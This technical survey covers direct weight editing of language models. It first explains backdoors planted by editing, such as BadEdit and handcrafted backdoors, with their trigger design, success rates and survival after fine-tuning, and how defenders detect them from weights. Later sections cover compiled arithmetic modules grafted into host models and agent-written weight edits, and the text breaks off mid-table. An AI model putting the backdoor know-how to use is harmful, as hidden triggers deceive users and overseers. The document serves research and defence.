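A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model give a response chosen by an attacker when a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input. On other inputs, the model behaves as before. Most backdoors come from training on poisoned examples, but someone who can change the weights can also write one directly, using methods similar to those for editing facts. The main difference is that a backdoor's key has to match its trigger in any text, rather than match one subject.

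### Why a backdoor is a useful test case

Whoever plants a backdoor can specify its trigger and response in advance. A researcher can then add the trigger to any text to get a pair of inputs that differ only in the trigger, as activation patching requires. The response can also be easy to measure. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless trigger that makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. They measured its effect as the difference between the average logits of a set of French words and a set of English words.

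A directly edited model can be compared with its unedited original, but Gaperon-8B has no such original because it learned its trigger during pretraining, along with the rest of its capabilities.

### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

The first backdoors written by direct weight editing were in image classifiers. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) looked for neurons they could remove from a trained classifier with almost no drop in accuracy. They changed the weights so that these neurons responded to a small visual pattern, then strengthened the neurons' connections to the score of a chosen class. Across four datasets and four network architectures, the edited classifiers assigned the chosen class to at least 96 percent of images with the pattern, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

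In the simpler networks, this method writes a whole path from the trigger's pixels to the class score, so the designer can describe both how the network detects the trigger and how it responds. Edits to language models usually write only one step of such a path.

### From one subject to many contexts

ROME can represent a subject with a single key, averaged over a few short prefixes. A trigger, however, has to work inside film reviews, news reports and questions, and the key at its position changes with the surrounding text. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded in *BadEdit* that one key could not represent a trigger across these contexts. Their method takes a separate key from each of a small set of example texts and pairs each key with a value that leads to the same response. It then writes the pairs into the down-projections of three consecutive MLP layers, using MEMIT's least-squares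 formula.

A simplified calculation shows what the extra keys contribute. Suppose that the key in example $i$ is $t + c_i$, where $t$ comes from the trigger and $c_i$ from the surrounding text. Let all these vectors have length one and be perpendicular to each other, let $C_0$ be the identity matrix, and let every example need the same residual $r$. For $n$ examples, MEMIT's update is then $r b^\top$ with

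$$b = \frac{n\,t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i}{n+2}.$$

In a new context, the key is $t + c_{\text{new}}$ and the layer adds $n/(n+2)$ of the residual, which is 33 percent with one example and 88 percent with 15. If one of the example texts appears without the trigger, its key is $c_i$ and the layer adds $1/(n+2)$ of the residual, which is 33 percent with one example and 6 percent with 15. The two fractions are equal with one example because nothing in a single key distinguishes the trigger from its surroundings. With more examples, the trigger dominates because it is the part they share. Real keys don't separate this cleanly, because the trigger's own contribution also varies with the context.

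BadEdit adds a second update of the same form to preserve ordinary performance on the task. This update is computed from texts without the trigger and their correct answers. Li and colleagues compute the two updates separately and add them, so the sum may not be the best solution for all the examples together. As in ROME, the values come from gradient descent.

This design has no gate, so the edited layer adds some of the response whenever a key overlaps with the trigger's keys. The model behaves normally as long as the added amount is too small to change its answer.

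### What BadEdit achieved

The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with 15 example texts per task. On two classification tasks, the planted rule was to label any text containing the trigger as "Negative" (for film reviews) or "Sports" (for news). The table gives success rates and clean accuracy for prompts that include a few solved examples. The fine-tuning column gives the success rate after Li and colleagues trained the edited model on the task's full clean training set.

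| Host model and task | Success rate (%) | Success after clean fine-tuning (%) | Clean accuracy, original model (%) | Clean accuracy, edited model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, reviews | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.12 | 86.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, news | 100.0 | 99.91 | 61.23 | 60.91 |
| GPT-J, reviews | 100.0 | 89.34 | 92.66 | 92.55 |
| GPT-J, news | 99.95 | 85.13 | 68.90 | 68.87 |

Clean accuracy without solved examples in the prompt was also almost unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because the original GPT-2 XL labels only 57.8 percent of the reviews correctly in that setting and so has little accuracy to lose. Better evidence that the edit did limited damage comes from CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, where GPT-2 XL's exact-match score went from 44.5 to 44.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached a success rate of 73.7 percent on reviews and cut the CoQA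 score by a quarter.

One robustness test suggests that the edit at least partly promotes a particular word, which is a narrower response than the rule implies. When Li and colleagues replaced the label "Negative" with "Bad" at test time, without solved examples in the prompt, the success rate fell from 100 to 61.5 percent in GPT-2 XL and to 58.3 percent in GPT-J. If the edit had made the model judge the review to be negative, the choice of word should have mattered less.

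Results on other models are inconsistent. Li and colleagues reported success rates of 91.6 to 100 percent in Falcon-7B and two Llama 2 models. But the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) found markedly lower success rates in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attributed the drop to redundancy among the parameters of larger models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, also tested three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 0 to 20.7 percent in five of the six combinations of model and task, and reached 40 percent in the other.

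The survey suggests that the additional layers of newer models dilute the edit, but its experiments did not measure this. Size alone is a poor explanation, because the smallest of the three models has fewer parameters than GPT-2 XL. The survey also used a stricter measure, which counts only texts that do not already have the target label and that the model labels correctly without the trigger. The model with the 40 percent result labelled only about a third of the news texts correctly, so that figure may be based on few texts. MEMIT's results on facts varied just as widely between studies, and the settings may again explain much of the difference. A researcher who wants a known backdoor in a new host model has to verify that the edit worked there.

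### Measuring the actual condition

A high success rate does not by itself show that the response depends on the trigger, because a model that labelled every article "Sports" would also score 100 percent. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) therefore also reports accuracy on clean inputs and the share of untriggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

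Even these numbers can miss a condition that is too broad, because ordinary test texts rarely contain anything like the trigger. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested edited models on six versions of each review. One contained the exact trigger, one was clean, and the other four contained similar strings or had the trigger in the wrong place. They also counted errors separately for positive and negative reviews, because new errors in one class can cancel improvements in the other. One edited model had a 100 percent success rate, and its clean accuracy rose by 0.34 percentage points. Yet on at least one of the four similar versions, its error rate for one class of review rose by 11 points. On reviews from a second website, the worst increase was 17 points, while clean accuracy did not change.

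Edits without a gate are likely to have this problem because their response grows with the similarity between keys. Trained backdoors can have it too. Gaperon-8B's trigger is three words in a fixed order, and it works in 98.9 percent of cases. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the words, four of the five other orders still worked about 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8 percent of the time. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens removed the effect of the individual attention heads that respond to it. The model learned a condition closer to "these three words, in almost any order" than to the phrase its trainers planted. Researchers who used the intended phrase as ground truth could therefore mark a correct description of the model's rule as wrong.

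### What the edits leave in the weights

A BadEdit change is easy to spot by comparing the edited model with the original. In GPT-2 XL, the edit can alter all 31 million weights in three matrices, but the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30, because each example adds at most one to the rank and the edit uses 15 triggered examples and up to 15 clean ones. Fine-tuning the whole model, by contrast, changes almost every matrix.

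Comparing a model's weights with the original's can also reveal what a trained backdoor does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, wrote a script that lists the vocabulary tokens most affected by a change in weights, without running any text through the model. A language model then read the list together with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. In tests on Gemma 3 270M, the backdoor made the model send web requests to a different host. The reader model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and correctly described the planted response in all 40. The defender does not need to know the trigger, because the weights that produce the response are present whatever the input.

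The same reader found 46 of the 47 when given the differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's on six ordinary tasks, so the backdoor had shifted the predictions slightly even without its trigger. When the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank matrices, the reader found none of 48 from the weight summary and 41 from the prediction differences. Adapter weights can still reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on statistics of the adapters' singular values, and it separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100 percent accuracy in three model families. Unlike Bulut's reader, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of poisoned adapters.

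The weights can also reveal a backdoor's trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports results for six backdoors trained into SmolLM2-360M. When defenders recovered a token from the weights and deleted it from every prompt, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 100 to 5 percent, with no loss of clean accuracy. Using the same token to edit the weights instead reduced the success rate to 10 percent.

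Detection is harder when the defender has only the suspect model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested this case on 114 models with backdoors in a few neurons of the last MLP layer and 103 unedited public models. The backdoors began as direct edits, and all but six were then refined by gradient steps on the edited weights. Two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, examined one model at a time. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of the edited models and only one unedited model, but gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent of the edited models and declared 93 percent of the unedited models clean, but it also declared 41 percent of the edited models clean.

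A simple statistical detector did better on a smaller test set. It combined five measurements of neurons in the last layer, such as the size of their weights and how closely a neuron's output vector matches the direction of one output token. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, so the test edits closely resembled the training edits. These rates may not apply to BadEdit, which spreads its change over whole matrices. Hong and colleagues doubted that any complete defence was possible, since an attacker who knows a defence can adapt to it.

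### What the editor still does not know

After a BadEdit edit, the editor knows the trigger, the intended response, the three edited matrices and every number added to them, but not which components detect the trigger. An edited matrix only receives a key, which unedited parts of the network build from the trigger's token vector and whatever attention has added to it from earlier text. The edit can respond to a pattern only if the lower layers already represent it at the trigger's position. This may be why Li and colleagues expect difficulty with triggers that are whole sentences or grammatical forms.

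The best available evidence on how transformers detect triggers comes from the trained backdoors in the Gaperon models. Kulumba and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time and found that heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last position. Detection is spread over many heads: none accounted for more than about 3 percent of the total effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) places the trigger's representation at a similar depth in three model sizes, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. Many of the heads involved also process French or German in ordinary text. A backdoor edited in after pretraining also has to rely on existing components, although a one-token trigger may need fewer of them than a nine-token phrase.

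Li and colleagues also did not identify the attention heads that carry the edit's signal to the last position. Heads above the edited layers have to do this because the trigger can appear in the middle of a review, but the model gives its label at the end.

They chose which layers to edit based on causal tracing of facts, but the edit worked across a wide range of layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, success was close to 100 percent for edits from layer 15 to layer 35, and clearly lower in the first ten layers and the last five. In the earliest layers, the key may not yet distinguish the trigger reliably across contexts, and near the end there may be too few attention heads left to move the signal. Patching experiments on the edited models could test both explanations.

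## Grafting compiled programs into a pretrained model

A weight-edited backdoor relies on layers that nobody designed to detect its trigger. By contrast, a *compiled module* is a set of transformer weights produced from a human-written program that specifies every step. The difficult part is *grafting*, which means joining the module to a host model so that both run in one forward pass. Early compilers avoided this problem by building a new transformer for each program. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, November 2026) shows how to compute the weights for exact arithmetic and add them to two pretrained language models without any gradient training.

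### From a program to heads and neurons

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match the operations of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. To move information between positions, a program first uses `select`, which compares values at every pair of positions and returns a grid of ones and zeros. It then uses `aggregate` to average a variable over the selected positions. Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head.

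Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns RASP programs into weights. Their program for computing the share of "x" tokens so far has three lines. On the input "x a c x", it runs as follows:

| Line of the program | Component that runs it | Result at the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Query and key matrices of a head in the second attention layer | Each token selects itself and all earlier ones |
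| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | $W_{OV}$ of the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are finite. It then reserves entries of the residual stream for each variable. A category gets one entry per possible value, and a number gets a single entry. The token "x" therefore has its own entry, which is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere. One neuron that reads this entry and writes to `is_x` would be enough for the first line.

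Tracr builds the attention head's query-key matrix so that selected positions score 1 and all others score 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. After the softmax, the selected positions share the attention equally and the others receive practically none. At the last token, the head gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4. $W_{OV}$ copies `is_x` into the entry for `frac_prevs`, giving (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 1/2. In some programs a token selects no positions, but softmax weights must still sum to 1. Tracr therefore starts every input with a special token that receives the attention when this happens.

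Lindner and colleagues list several ways compiled models are unrealistic. Each variable keeps its own orthogonal part of the residual stream even in layers that don't use the variable, whereas real models probably reuse dimensions. The variables also line up with individual entries of the stream, so a researcher can read the computation directly from the activations. RASP programs produce definite outputs and can't express a component that only makes some tokens more likely. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way, and regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

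A compiled model can lose its ground truth when it is made more realistic. Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled model's weights and trained only a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the uncompressed model was only about 0.8. The compressed model had replaced the separate entries for each target position with a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

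Other compilers accept richer programs. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compile a language for rule-based symbol manipulation into a modified transformer with only attention layers, and show that the language is Turing-universal. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, runs compiled C programs in a transformer with 4.7 million parameters that executes one instruction per forward pass. Both transformers are also purpose-built and have no pretrained host.

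### Recovering a number after normalization

Researchers first joined compiled modules to language models by training the connection. Sah reports that Weng and colleagues (2024) fused compiled rule modules with pretrained models through adapters trained by gradient descent. Tracr-Injection, described earlier, trained the host model itself to imitate a compiled program.

Computing the connection by formula is harder because modern hosts lack features that Tracr relies on. RMSNorm multiplies the vector at each token by a factor $\lambda$, roughly one over its root mean square, so a module that writes 3 into the stream reads back $3\lambda$. Sah's design allows $\lambda$ to vary by a factor of more than 250. A fixed threshold can't reliably distinguish a value of 3 from a value of 1 under these conditions, because the 3 arrives as 1.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the 1 arrives as 2 when $\lambda$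 is 2.

The MLP layers in Sah's two hosts have no bias terms, so they also lack a constant to compare a signal with. They are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of its input $h$:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(w \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

SiLU never increases a number's absolute value, so multiplying $h$ by $\lambda$ limits the output to $\lambda^2$ times a fixed bound. The output approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, so no single layer of this kind can return 1 at every scale of $h$ whenever a value exceeds a threshold.

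Sah's solution is to store a known reference $r$ beside each payload $x$. Normalization multiplies both by the same $\lambda$, which leaves the ratio $x/r$ unchanged. The MLP can compute this ratio because of the identity

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^u r)\,(-e^u x)\,du = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r > 0.$$

To verify it, we use $\mathrm{SiLU}(-t) = -t/(1+e^t)$ and substitute $t = e^u r$. The integral becomes $(x/r)\int_0^\infty t/(e^t+1)\,dt$, and the remaining integral equals $\pi^2/12$.

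A layer can only add up a finite number of neurons, so Sah replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced values $u = k\Delta$:

$$\frac{x}{r} \approx \frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{k\Delta} r)\,(-e^{k\Delta} x).$$

Each term is one neuron with both input weights equal to $-e^{k\Delta}$ and an output weight of $12\Delta/\pi^2$. Multiplying $r$ and $x$ by $\lambda$ shifts the summed curve by $\ln\lambda$, which hardly changes the total if the grid is wide enough. With $\Delta = 0.55$, the spacing causes a relative error of less than one part in 100,000.

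For $x = 3$ and $r = 1$, the neuron with $k = 0$ gives $\mathrm{SiLU}(-1)\times(-3)$, or about 0.81. If normalization divides both numbers by ten, the same neuron gives about 0.014. The sum over a wide grid is close to 3 in both cases.

Computing a threshold takes two layers. The first computes $p = \gamma\, s\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$, where $s$ is proportional to $x - \tau r$ and $\gamma$ is a constant. $p$ is large when $x$ is well above $\tau r$ and almost zero when $x$ is well below it. The next layer uses the same sum to divide $p$ by itself. The result is 1 if $p$ is large enough to register on the grid and almost 0 otherwise.

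### Reading from the right token

A module for addition also has to fetch digits from particular earlier positions. Many modern models mark position with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. If a head should read the token exactly $d_0$ places back, a token that is $\delta$ places away from the target gets a score proportional to

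$$S(\delta) = \sum_m w_m \cos(\delta\omega_m), \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

The host model fixes the frequencies $\omega_m$, and the designer chooses the weights $w_m$. In models built for long texts, many of the rotations are slow. Sah found that with positive weights, $S$ stayed at 0.61 or higher for the unwanted tokens, so the head would mix their contents into the result. Giving some frequencies negative weights brings $S$ down to −0.355 or lower at every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens.

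Tokens without data for the module have keys of zero, so they score 0. If the target token holds data, it scores highest. Otherwise, the head attends mainly to blank tokens, which contribute nothing. The head copies the reference along with the payload, so the next MLP layer can divide out the scale at the token they came from.

This solution works for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which uses attention in all 40 layers. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, 24 of the 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries a recurrent memory from token to token. Sah sets the decay in the added parts so high that this memory clears at every step, then uses the layer's short convolution to move values forward by up to three tokens. Repeating the move carries them up to nine tokens. The eight ordinary attention layers stay as they were.

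### Adding width to the residual stream

The module needs entries of the residual stream for its variables, and the host already uses all of them to some degree. Let $h$ be the stream's vector, with $d$ entries, and let the columns of $U$ be $K$ perpendicular unit directions to clear for the module. The average squared length removed from the host's signal is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U^\top h\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top \Sigma U) \;\ge\; \sigma_{d-K+1} + \dots + \sigma_d,$$

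where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ and $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ are its eigenvalues. The best choice is to clear the $K$ least-used directions. Even these carry some signal, because all the eigenvalues are positive, so clearing them must lose information.

Experiments show that the loss matters, which the bound alone can't establish because small eigenvalues could belong to directions the host hardly needs. When Sah cleared the least-used directions in Granite without retraining, perplexity rose from 14.3 to 1,742.8. The module still produced the right integer on 97.5 percent of arithmetic problems, but the damaged host failed every test of continuing a sentence after the answer. Clearing only 48 of the 2,560 directions changed the model's next-token predictions 43 to 69 times as much as adding new width for the complete module did.

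Sah therefore appends $K$ new entries to the stream, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and sets all weights between old and new entries to zero. Normalization needs a correction. RMSNorm divides the squared length by the number of entries, so adding entries that are close to zero lowers the mean square and makes the normalized vector too long. Multiplying the host's normalization gains by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+K}}$$

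cancels this effect. The factor is 0.83 for Granite and 0.71 for Qwen. The values that the module writes also add to the squared length, and this slightly shrinks the host's own signals. If the module's entries have 1 percent of the host's squared length, the host's normalized input changes by at most about 0.5 percent.

The new entries have to stay aligned with the axes because RMSNorm applies a separate gain to each entry. When Sah rotated the stream so that old and new entries mixed, arithmetic accuracy fell to zero and perplexity exceeded 100 million in both hosts. Lindner and colleagues considered axis alignment an unrealistic property of compiled models, but this graft requires it.

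Qwen also uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output logits. A new entry that marks a token as a 7 for the module would therefore also raise the logit for 7 at the output. Sah writes each mark into a pair of entries and gives them final gains of +255 and −255, so their contributions cancel unless the module writes different values to the two entries.

### How well the arithmetic works

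In Granite, layers 0 to 10 find the two numbers and the operator, layers 11 to 29 calculate, and layers 30 to 39 write out the answer. The tokenizer groups one to three digits into a token, so the module has to handle 51 ways of splitting numbers of up to six digits. The Granite module has 1.33 million nonzero weights, compared with 3.66 billion in the host, and the Qwen module has 2.39 million. All of these weights come from formulas or the design, although by default Sah centres the grids on typical vector sizes measured by running the host on unlabelled text. Estimating these sizes from the weights alone gave nearly the same accuracy.

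The main test has 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, with signed numbers of up to six digits. In multiplication, the two numbers can have at most seven digits in total. The modules scored 99.17 percent in Granite and 100 percent in Qwen, counting only the part of the answer written while the module is active. When the whole integer was scored, the results were 97.08 and 99.50 percent, compared with 15.67 and 47.33 percent for the original hosts.

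Most of the difference arises after the module has finished. Given −4 × 224865, the Qwen module wrote the correct −899460 and stopped, but the host then added another zero. Granite sometimes added a decimal part, and counting those answers as wrong lowers its score to 90.75 percent. Such errors are much rarer when the problem is part of a sentence. Across a wider range of formats, the whole-integer scores were 94.07 percent for Granite and 96.60 percent for Qwen. One of the harder formats has no spaces, as in "888+-25=". The tokenizer merges "+-" into one token, which the module does not recognise, so it produces no output.

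Numerical precision explains Granite's other errors. The main test ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 64 and 128 are half a unit apart. Long multiplication adds columns of digits, and an error of half a unit can change a carry. In one case, −348 × 29 came out as −9082 instead of −10092. In 32-bit arithmetic, the module scored 100 percent in Granite. Sah proves that 32-bit carries are correct for column sums up to 81, because the worst-case error is below 0.24. The corresponding bound for bfloat16 is 1.43. Division depends on precision even more. A simulated six-digit divider was right on all 10,000 pairs in 32-bit arithmetic and on 56 percent in bfloat16.

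On a separate set of problems and texts, Sah removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Version | Arithmetic, Granite (%) | Arithmetic, Qwen (%) | Perplexity, Granite | Perplexity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original host | 24.7 | 73.7 | 42.10 | 29.81 |
| Complete graft | 96.7 | 99.7 | 42.06 | 29.84 |
| Added width without a working module | 24.7 | 73.3 | 42.04 | 29.84 |
| One scale instead of the grid | 8.3 | 20.0 | 43.79 | 1,399.6 |
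| Positive RoPE weights (Granite) or lasting memory (Qwen) | 15.0 | 51.1 | 42.05 | 29.84 |
| No $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$ correction | 92.2 | 50.0 | 82.27 | 275.9 |

These results support most of the design and rule out extra width as the source of the improvement. The paired entries for Qwen's shared embeddings appear to matter least. Replacing each pair with a single entry left accuracy at 100 percent on 150 problems and did not change perplexity, probably because the marks were already very small.

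The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative. Sah trained LoRA adapters on 12,800 arithmetic examples, and they scored 42.2 percent in Granite and 61.7 percent in Qwen. The unmodified Qwen scored 73.7 percent on the same measure, so the training made it worse. This baseline is therefore little evidence of how well careful fine-tuning would do.

The evidence that the module does not impair the host's other abilities is stronger. Outside the module's range, a gate drives its neurons' inputs so far below zero that the computer rounds their output to exactly zero. The module was inactive on all 10,400 prompts outside that range, which included news, program code, decimals and chains of operations. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 73.2 to 74.2 percent in Granite and from 75.6 to 76.4 percent in Qwen.

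Each new architecture still needs its own analysis. Sah tried a smaller module, for Boolean logic, in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, whose last 18 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. When the module's attention heads were in those last 18, the host model overwrote their keys and values, and accuracy was 48 percent. Accuracy rose to 100 percent after Sah moved the heads to earlier layers and corrected for Gemma's additional scaling steps.

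### Placing the module before the host

A module can also run in its own layers. Agrawal's QwenPU (2026) puts a compiled processor with a vector unit in front of the layers of Qwen3.5-4B. The processor can run a small story-writing model as a C program. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, estimate that producing one character of a story this way takes about 25,000 host tokens. They used the same layout but compiled a story generator directly into the added layers, so each forward pass produces one character.

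The main model has 40 compiled layers followed by the 24 layers of the host, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each of its 8,192 new tokens stands for one of 64 characters at one of 128 positions. On ordinary text, every part of the compiled circuit outputs exactly zero. On the character tokens, the circuit computes the next character and sets a flag that makes the host's layers add nothing. In tests of 300 characters, the output matched that of a separate integer version of the generator. On ordinary prompts, 15 of 16 continuations were the same as the original host's.

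Direct compilation limited what the generator could be. Its neurons output 1 if an integer sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, which the compiler implements as

$$[z \ge \theta] = \max(0,\, z-\theta+1) - \max(0,\, z-\theta).$$

The sums have to stay small because bfloat16 can't represent every integer above 256 exactly. The resulting generator predicts stories less well than the one QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. The added width also makes the combined model large, at 18.1 gigabytes.

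LM² provides a different kind of ground truth from Sah's arithmetic. Chawla and Dhiman trained the story generator's 5.7 million nonzero weights by gradient descent, then used a formula to translate them into host layers. They know every operation the generator performs, but not why those operations produce one character instead of another. A researcher could use LM² to test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it explains the generator correctly.

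### What the host still does

The host does almost nothing while the LM² circuit writes a story. Skipping the host's 24 layers on character tokens doesn't change the output, so Chawla and Dhiman skip them to save time. The host is mainly used earlier, to identify requests for stories and write the opening sentence. It classified 56 of 60 messages correctly. A separate program compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no" to determine whether to start the circuit.

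In Sah's models, the host and the module both run at every token, but no weights connect them. They interact only through the shared normalization factor and the final logits. In eight cases that Sah traced, the module raised the logit of each answer token by at least 66, enough to override almost any difference between the host's logits. The module identifies digits from its own entries in the embeddings, so it doesn't use the host's learned features. Separating the module from the host is therefore an easier problem for an interpretability method than finding a learned circuit that shares its dimensions with others.

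The host matters much more once the answer is part of the text. An early version of the Granite module wrote each digit as a separate token, although Granite normally groups up to three. On 60 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 68.3 to 36.7 percent. In 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, the module's arithmetic was correct but the host misread the digits, for example by copying "6" and "4" as 6.4. The original Granite made similar mistakes when Sah gave it two of these texts with the last number split into single digits. When Sah changed the module to write digits in Granite's usual groups, accuracy rose to 70 percent.

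## Modules and edits written by AI agents

Sah derived the formulas for the arithmetic module before computing any weights. In November 2026, other researchers began to leave the design to AI agents. An agent inspects a model's weights and activations, writes code that computes new weights, tests the result and revises it. It does this without backpropagation, which computes the gradients in ordinary training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named this practice *weight-space programming* in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

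An agent can add new parts to a model without changing the original weights, or it can change weights the model already uses. Rivadeneira Quintero tested added parts at the largest scale so far. Takehi and colleagues changed existing weights, as did most of the studies that followed.

### Fifty passes and a sealed test

Rivadeneira Quintero gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, one task and one small host model per session. The agent could analyse the weights without limit, but it could run the model only 50 times. Each run, or *pass*, covered up to 512 prompts. For addition, the practice problems had at most 12 digits per number, and the software blocked longer ones. The agent could check its accuracy at each length on a validation set, but it never saw the problems in that set. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the final test problems, the hypotheses and the criteria for success before the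 first session, and tested each finished module once.

Problems with more than 12 digits therefore test whether a module works at lengths the agent could not try. The validation scores helped the agent a little. In one of the ten addition sessions, it saw a score of 14 percent at 20 digits and revised the module. In the other nine, every score it requested was 100 percent at every length.

The agent also had a manual based on earlier development sessions. For multiplication and some of the reasoning tasks, the manual contained designs that had worked, so success on those tasks shows that a new agent can turn a known design into working weights. For two other tasks, the manual specified only what to compute, and the agent had to devise the circuit.

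### Gates that are exactly zero

The agent adds heads or neurons to an existing layer in groups. It multiplies each group's output by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. A typical gate has the form

$$G(x) = \prod_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x - \theta_i).$$

Each factor tests one condition, and the gate closes if any factor is zero. The group then adds exactly zero, leaving the stream bit-for-bit unchanged. A smooth function such as SiLU only approaches zero, so Sah's gates relied on rounding to reach it.

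Even if the gate is exactly zero whenever its conditions are not met, a prompt that resembles the intended one can also meet them, so the editor still has to measure how often the gate opens on other text.

### An addition module, layer by layer

One of the ten addition modules consists of 90 attention heads and 330 neurons in six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It responds to prompts such as "What is 467 + 238? Reply with only the final number." The two numbers always have the same length, and this host turns each digit into a separate token. The module does all its work at the token that marks the assistant's turn and at the answer tokens after it. For the first digit of the answer, 705, the steps are:

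| Edited layer | What the added parts compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whether "Reply" is at the expected distance before the assistant's turn | Yes, so the module switches on |
| Second | The number of digits in each operand | 3 |
| Third | The two digits in the current column | 4 and 2 |
| Fourth and fifth | The carry from the columns to the right | 1 |
| Sixth | (4 + 2 + 1) mod 10 | Higher logit for "7" |

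The module needs the number of digits in the second operand to line up the columns. The second operand always ends at the same distance from the assistant's turn, but the distance to the first operand grows with the length of the second. The second layer therefore writes this length as a set of rotation angles, like those RoPE uses to mark position. In the third layer, the new heads rotate their queries by these angles, which shifts their attention to the correct digits.

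Carries are harder, because the model writes the answer from left to right and needs each carry before it reaches the columns that produce it. Count the columns from the right. Let $g_j$ be 1 if the digits in column $j$ sum to 10 or more, which starts a carry. Let $p_j$ be 1 if they sum to exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry it receives. The carry into column $i$ is then

$$c_i = g_{i-1} + p_{i-1}\,g_{i-2} + p_{i-1}\,p_{i-2}\,g_{i-3} + \dots$$

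In the example, 7 + 8 starts a carry and 6 + 3 passes it on, so the second term is 1.

The module computes only a fixed number of these terms, so it can fail on a long run of columns that sum to 9. With random digits, 10% of columns sum to 9 and 45% start a carry. If a module fails after five consecutive columns that sum to 9, the final test of 3,000 problems would contain about 0.15 failures on average. A perfect score on random problems is therefore almost no evidence that the module handles long carries. A few problems with long runs of columns that sum to 9 would be a much better test.

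### Multiplication and BIG-Bench Hard

For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained LoRA adapters on 25,600 examples, as many prompts as 50 passes can hold. On addition in the 1.5-billion-parameter host, the adapter scored 91.5 percent on numbers of up to 12 digits, 13.0 percent from 13 to 20 digits, and zero from 21 to 30 digits. All ten modules were still exact at 21 to 30 digits. The comparison is fair for this budget, but other training methods are known to generalize better to long numbers.

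For multiplication, the agent could practise on numbers of up to 6 digits, and all ten modules were exact on numbers of up to 20 digits. The remaining tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They involve tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps, working out who is lying, checking whether a walk ends where it began, and evaluating logical expressions. Some of the circuits are very simple, such as those for the liar problems, which count the words for lying and answer "yes" if the count is even.

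The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, followed by Gemma-3-1B-it. It leaves out sessions that produced no module.

| Task | Modules, usual wording | Modules, new wording | LoRA, usual wording | LoRA, new wording |
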